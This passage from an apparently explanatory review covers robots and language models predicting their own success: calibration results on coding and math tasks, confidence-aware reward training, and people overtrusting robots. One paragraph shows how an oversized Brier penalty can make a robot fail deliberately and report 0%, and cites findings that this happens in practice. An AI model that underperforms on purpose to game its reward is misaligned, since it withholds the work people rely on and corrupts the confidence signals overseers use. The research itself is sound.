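| Vehicle, first level with extra data | 0.985 | 3.9% |
| Vehicle, second level | 0.939 | 0.7% |
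| Sawyer arm, first level | 0.774 | 24.4% |
| Sawyer arm, first level with extra data | 0.886 | 17.1% |
| Sawyer arm, second level | 0.948 | 2.6% |

Calibration improved substantially, although standard methods for recalibrating the first-level estimates did about equally well. Those methods barely change the AUC, because they adjust the probabilities without changing their order.

At the first level, AUC measures how well the robot separates successful runs from failed ones, while at the second it measures how well the robot separates its correct predictions from its incorrect ones. The rise from 0.774 to 0.948 therefore doesn't mean the robot became that much better at predicting success.

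The data consist of thousands of moments from far fewer runs, and the arm's data cover only normal conditions and camera failures. A new kind of fault could cause errors at both levels. Cao and colleagues also note that the check needs extra training data and an estimate of task progress, which is hard to define for complex jobs.

A third level could assess the second, but each added level helps only if it has a record of outcomes to learn from.

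### When language models predict their own success

Robots that plan with language models depend on how accurately those models estimate their own abilities. Much of the evidence on this accuracy comes from programming, where automatic tests show whether a solution works.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict, before trying, whether they would solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't.

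In another experiment, the researchers offered each model nine contracts in a row. The model earned $1 for solving a task, lost $1 for failing and could decline any contract. It could solve about half of the tasks, so accepting them all would earn nothing on average. Some models, including Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, made much more money after seeing their own failures, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. They got only slightly better at telling which tasks they could do. All the models made roughly rational decisions given their estimates of their chances of success, so their poor decisions came from inaccurate estimates.

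A model might be expected to judge its work better once it has finished. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 100 harder programming tasks, using a separate copy of each model to review the completed work:

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Predictions made before the work began tended to separate successes from failures slightly better than these reviews, though the differences weren't statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution makes the reviewer less critical. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-5.2-Codex, confidence fell by about the same amount for good and bad solutions, so the reviewer became more pessimistic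 but no better at finding failures.

More capable models can still be badly overconfident. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis, a field of mathematics, and estimate its chance of solving each. Its average estimate for the 87 problems in the main analysis was 61.7%, but it solved nine of them, or 10.3%.

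The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by assigning every problem a 50% chance, or the roughly 0.09 from assigning 10%. Its ranking of the problems was still useful, since it solved four of the 17 to which it gave at least a 75% chance and five of the other 70. Because the model picked the problems itself and kept only those it rated at 50% or more, the list probably contained many that it had overrated. The gap between its forecasts and its results might be smaller for tasks that someone else chose.

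A robot with this kind of self-knowledge could help a person choose which of several boxes to give it first. But the person shouldn't compare the robot's stated chance of success with a threshold of 0.87 until someone has corrected that estimate using real deliveries.

### Training a model to report accurately

Developers can reward accurate confidence as well as correct answers. Damani and colleagues trained a small language model on questions, some of which had necessary information removed. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model got 63.0% right with a calibration error of 0.37. When they also penalized inaccurate confidence by subtracting the Brier score from the reward, it got 62.1% right and the error fell to 0.03. On other kinds of questions, the model trained with this penalty had an error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model rewarded only for correct answers.

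The balance between the two rewards matters because too large a penalty for inaccurate confidence can make deliberate failure the better choice. Suppose a robot gets 1 point for delivering a box, minus the Brier penalty. If it has a 30% chance of success, trying and reporting 30% scores 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09 on average, which is better than the 0 it would get by dropping the box on purpose and reporting 0%. If the penalty were four times as large, trying would score −0.54, and the robot would do better to drop the box. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that badly designed rewards can produce such behaviour in practice. They also give conditions under which a reward encourages both correct answers and accurate confidence.

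For longer jobs, the model has to predict the final outcome at every step. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a language model to do this on simulated household tasks, which it carried out through text. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed as many tasks as before. From the first step, it was better at recognising tasks it would fail, but it was less able to tell which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. A robot with the same limitation might correctly predict that it will often drop heavy boxes, but fail to detect that the one it is holding is slipping.

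### From programs to physical skills

These results apply only partly to robots. The KnowNo experiments showed that a robot can choose an acceptable plan and still fail to carry it out. Even if a planner is accurate about its plans, a person relying on it may therefore misjudge whether the robot can carry them out.

*HELP* (2025) describes a household robot with a program that judged whether requests were feasible. The program was right 77% of the time. It correctly rejected requests to write Python code, but accepted "assemble a jigsaw puzzle" and "fold and put away the laundry", although the robot could only pick things up. In a test on a real robot, 12 of 15 tasks succeeded. Even with a perfect plan, a task could fail because the robot couldn't find an object, missed its grasp or dropped what it was holding.

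General models also have trouble choosing movements. In *MotorMind* (2026), vision-language models chose the right type of robot action between 18.75% and 60% of the time, and made mistakes in judging progress and completion. *Uncertainty in Action* (2025) found that calibration varied between models when agents acted in changing surroundings.

It is therefore reasonable to expect overconfidence from a robot that relies on a language model's opinion of itself, but the size of the error in programming is a poor guide to its size in carrying boxes. The error can also change differently over time. In the programming experiments by Barkan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, while in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* a robot controller's estimates could become more reliable as the task progressed. The NAO should base its estimate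 on measurements of its motors and its record with similar boxes, and use the language model mainly to put the estimate into words.

### People who follow a robot they have seen fail

People's own experience with a robot protects them from its bad reports only if they act on that experience. Robinette and colleagues challenged the assumption that they do in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), an influential study of robots that guide people out of buildings. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), from the same line of research, summarises the finding that people tended to follow the robot in an emergency regardless of its earlier mistakes. It adds that many of the factors behind this remained unexplored, and proposes virtual reality as a more practical way to study them.

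Later work suggests that people don't always follow robots. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes a simulation in which participants could follow a robot or join groups of people running to a different exit, and most followed the crowd. Perhaps people in an emergency look for any guidance, and a robot is persuasive when it is the only guide available.

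Someone deciding whether a robot should carry a box has more time and can carry it themselves, so these results don't show that office workers would ignore a robot's failures. But participants in the crater experiment, who faced no emergency, also tended to follow the robot's reports when they were random.

Researchers could give one group of participants accurate reports on the 100 boxes, a second group no reports, and a third the accurate reports shuffled among the boxes. Shuffling keeps the number of "easy" and "hard" reports the same but removes the information about individual boxes. Participants who followed accurate reports would average 838 points, while those who followed shuffled ones would average about 410, less than the 600 they could get by carrying every box themselves. The test should run long enough for participants to see many drops. If the third group keeps delegating the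 boxes marked "easy", people will probably also follow a robot whose self-model has become inaccurate, and someone other than the user will have to monitor its record.
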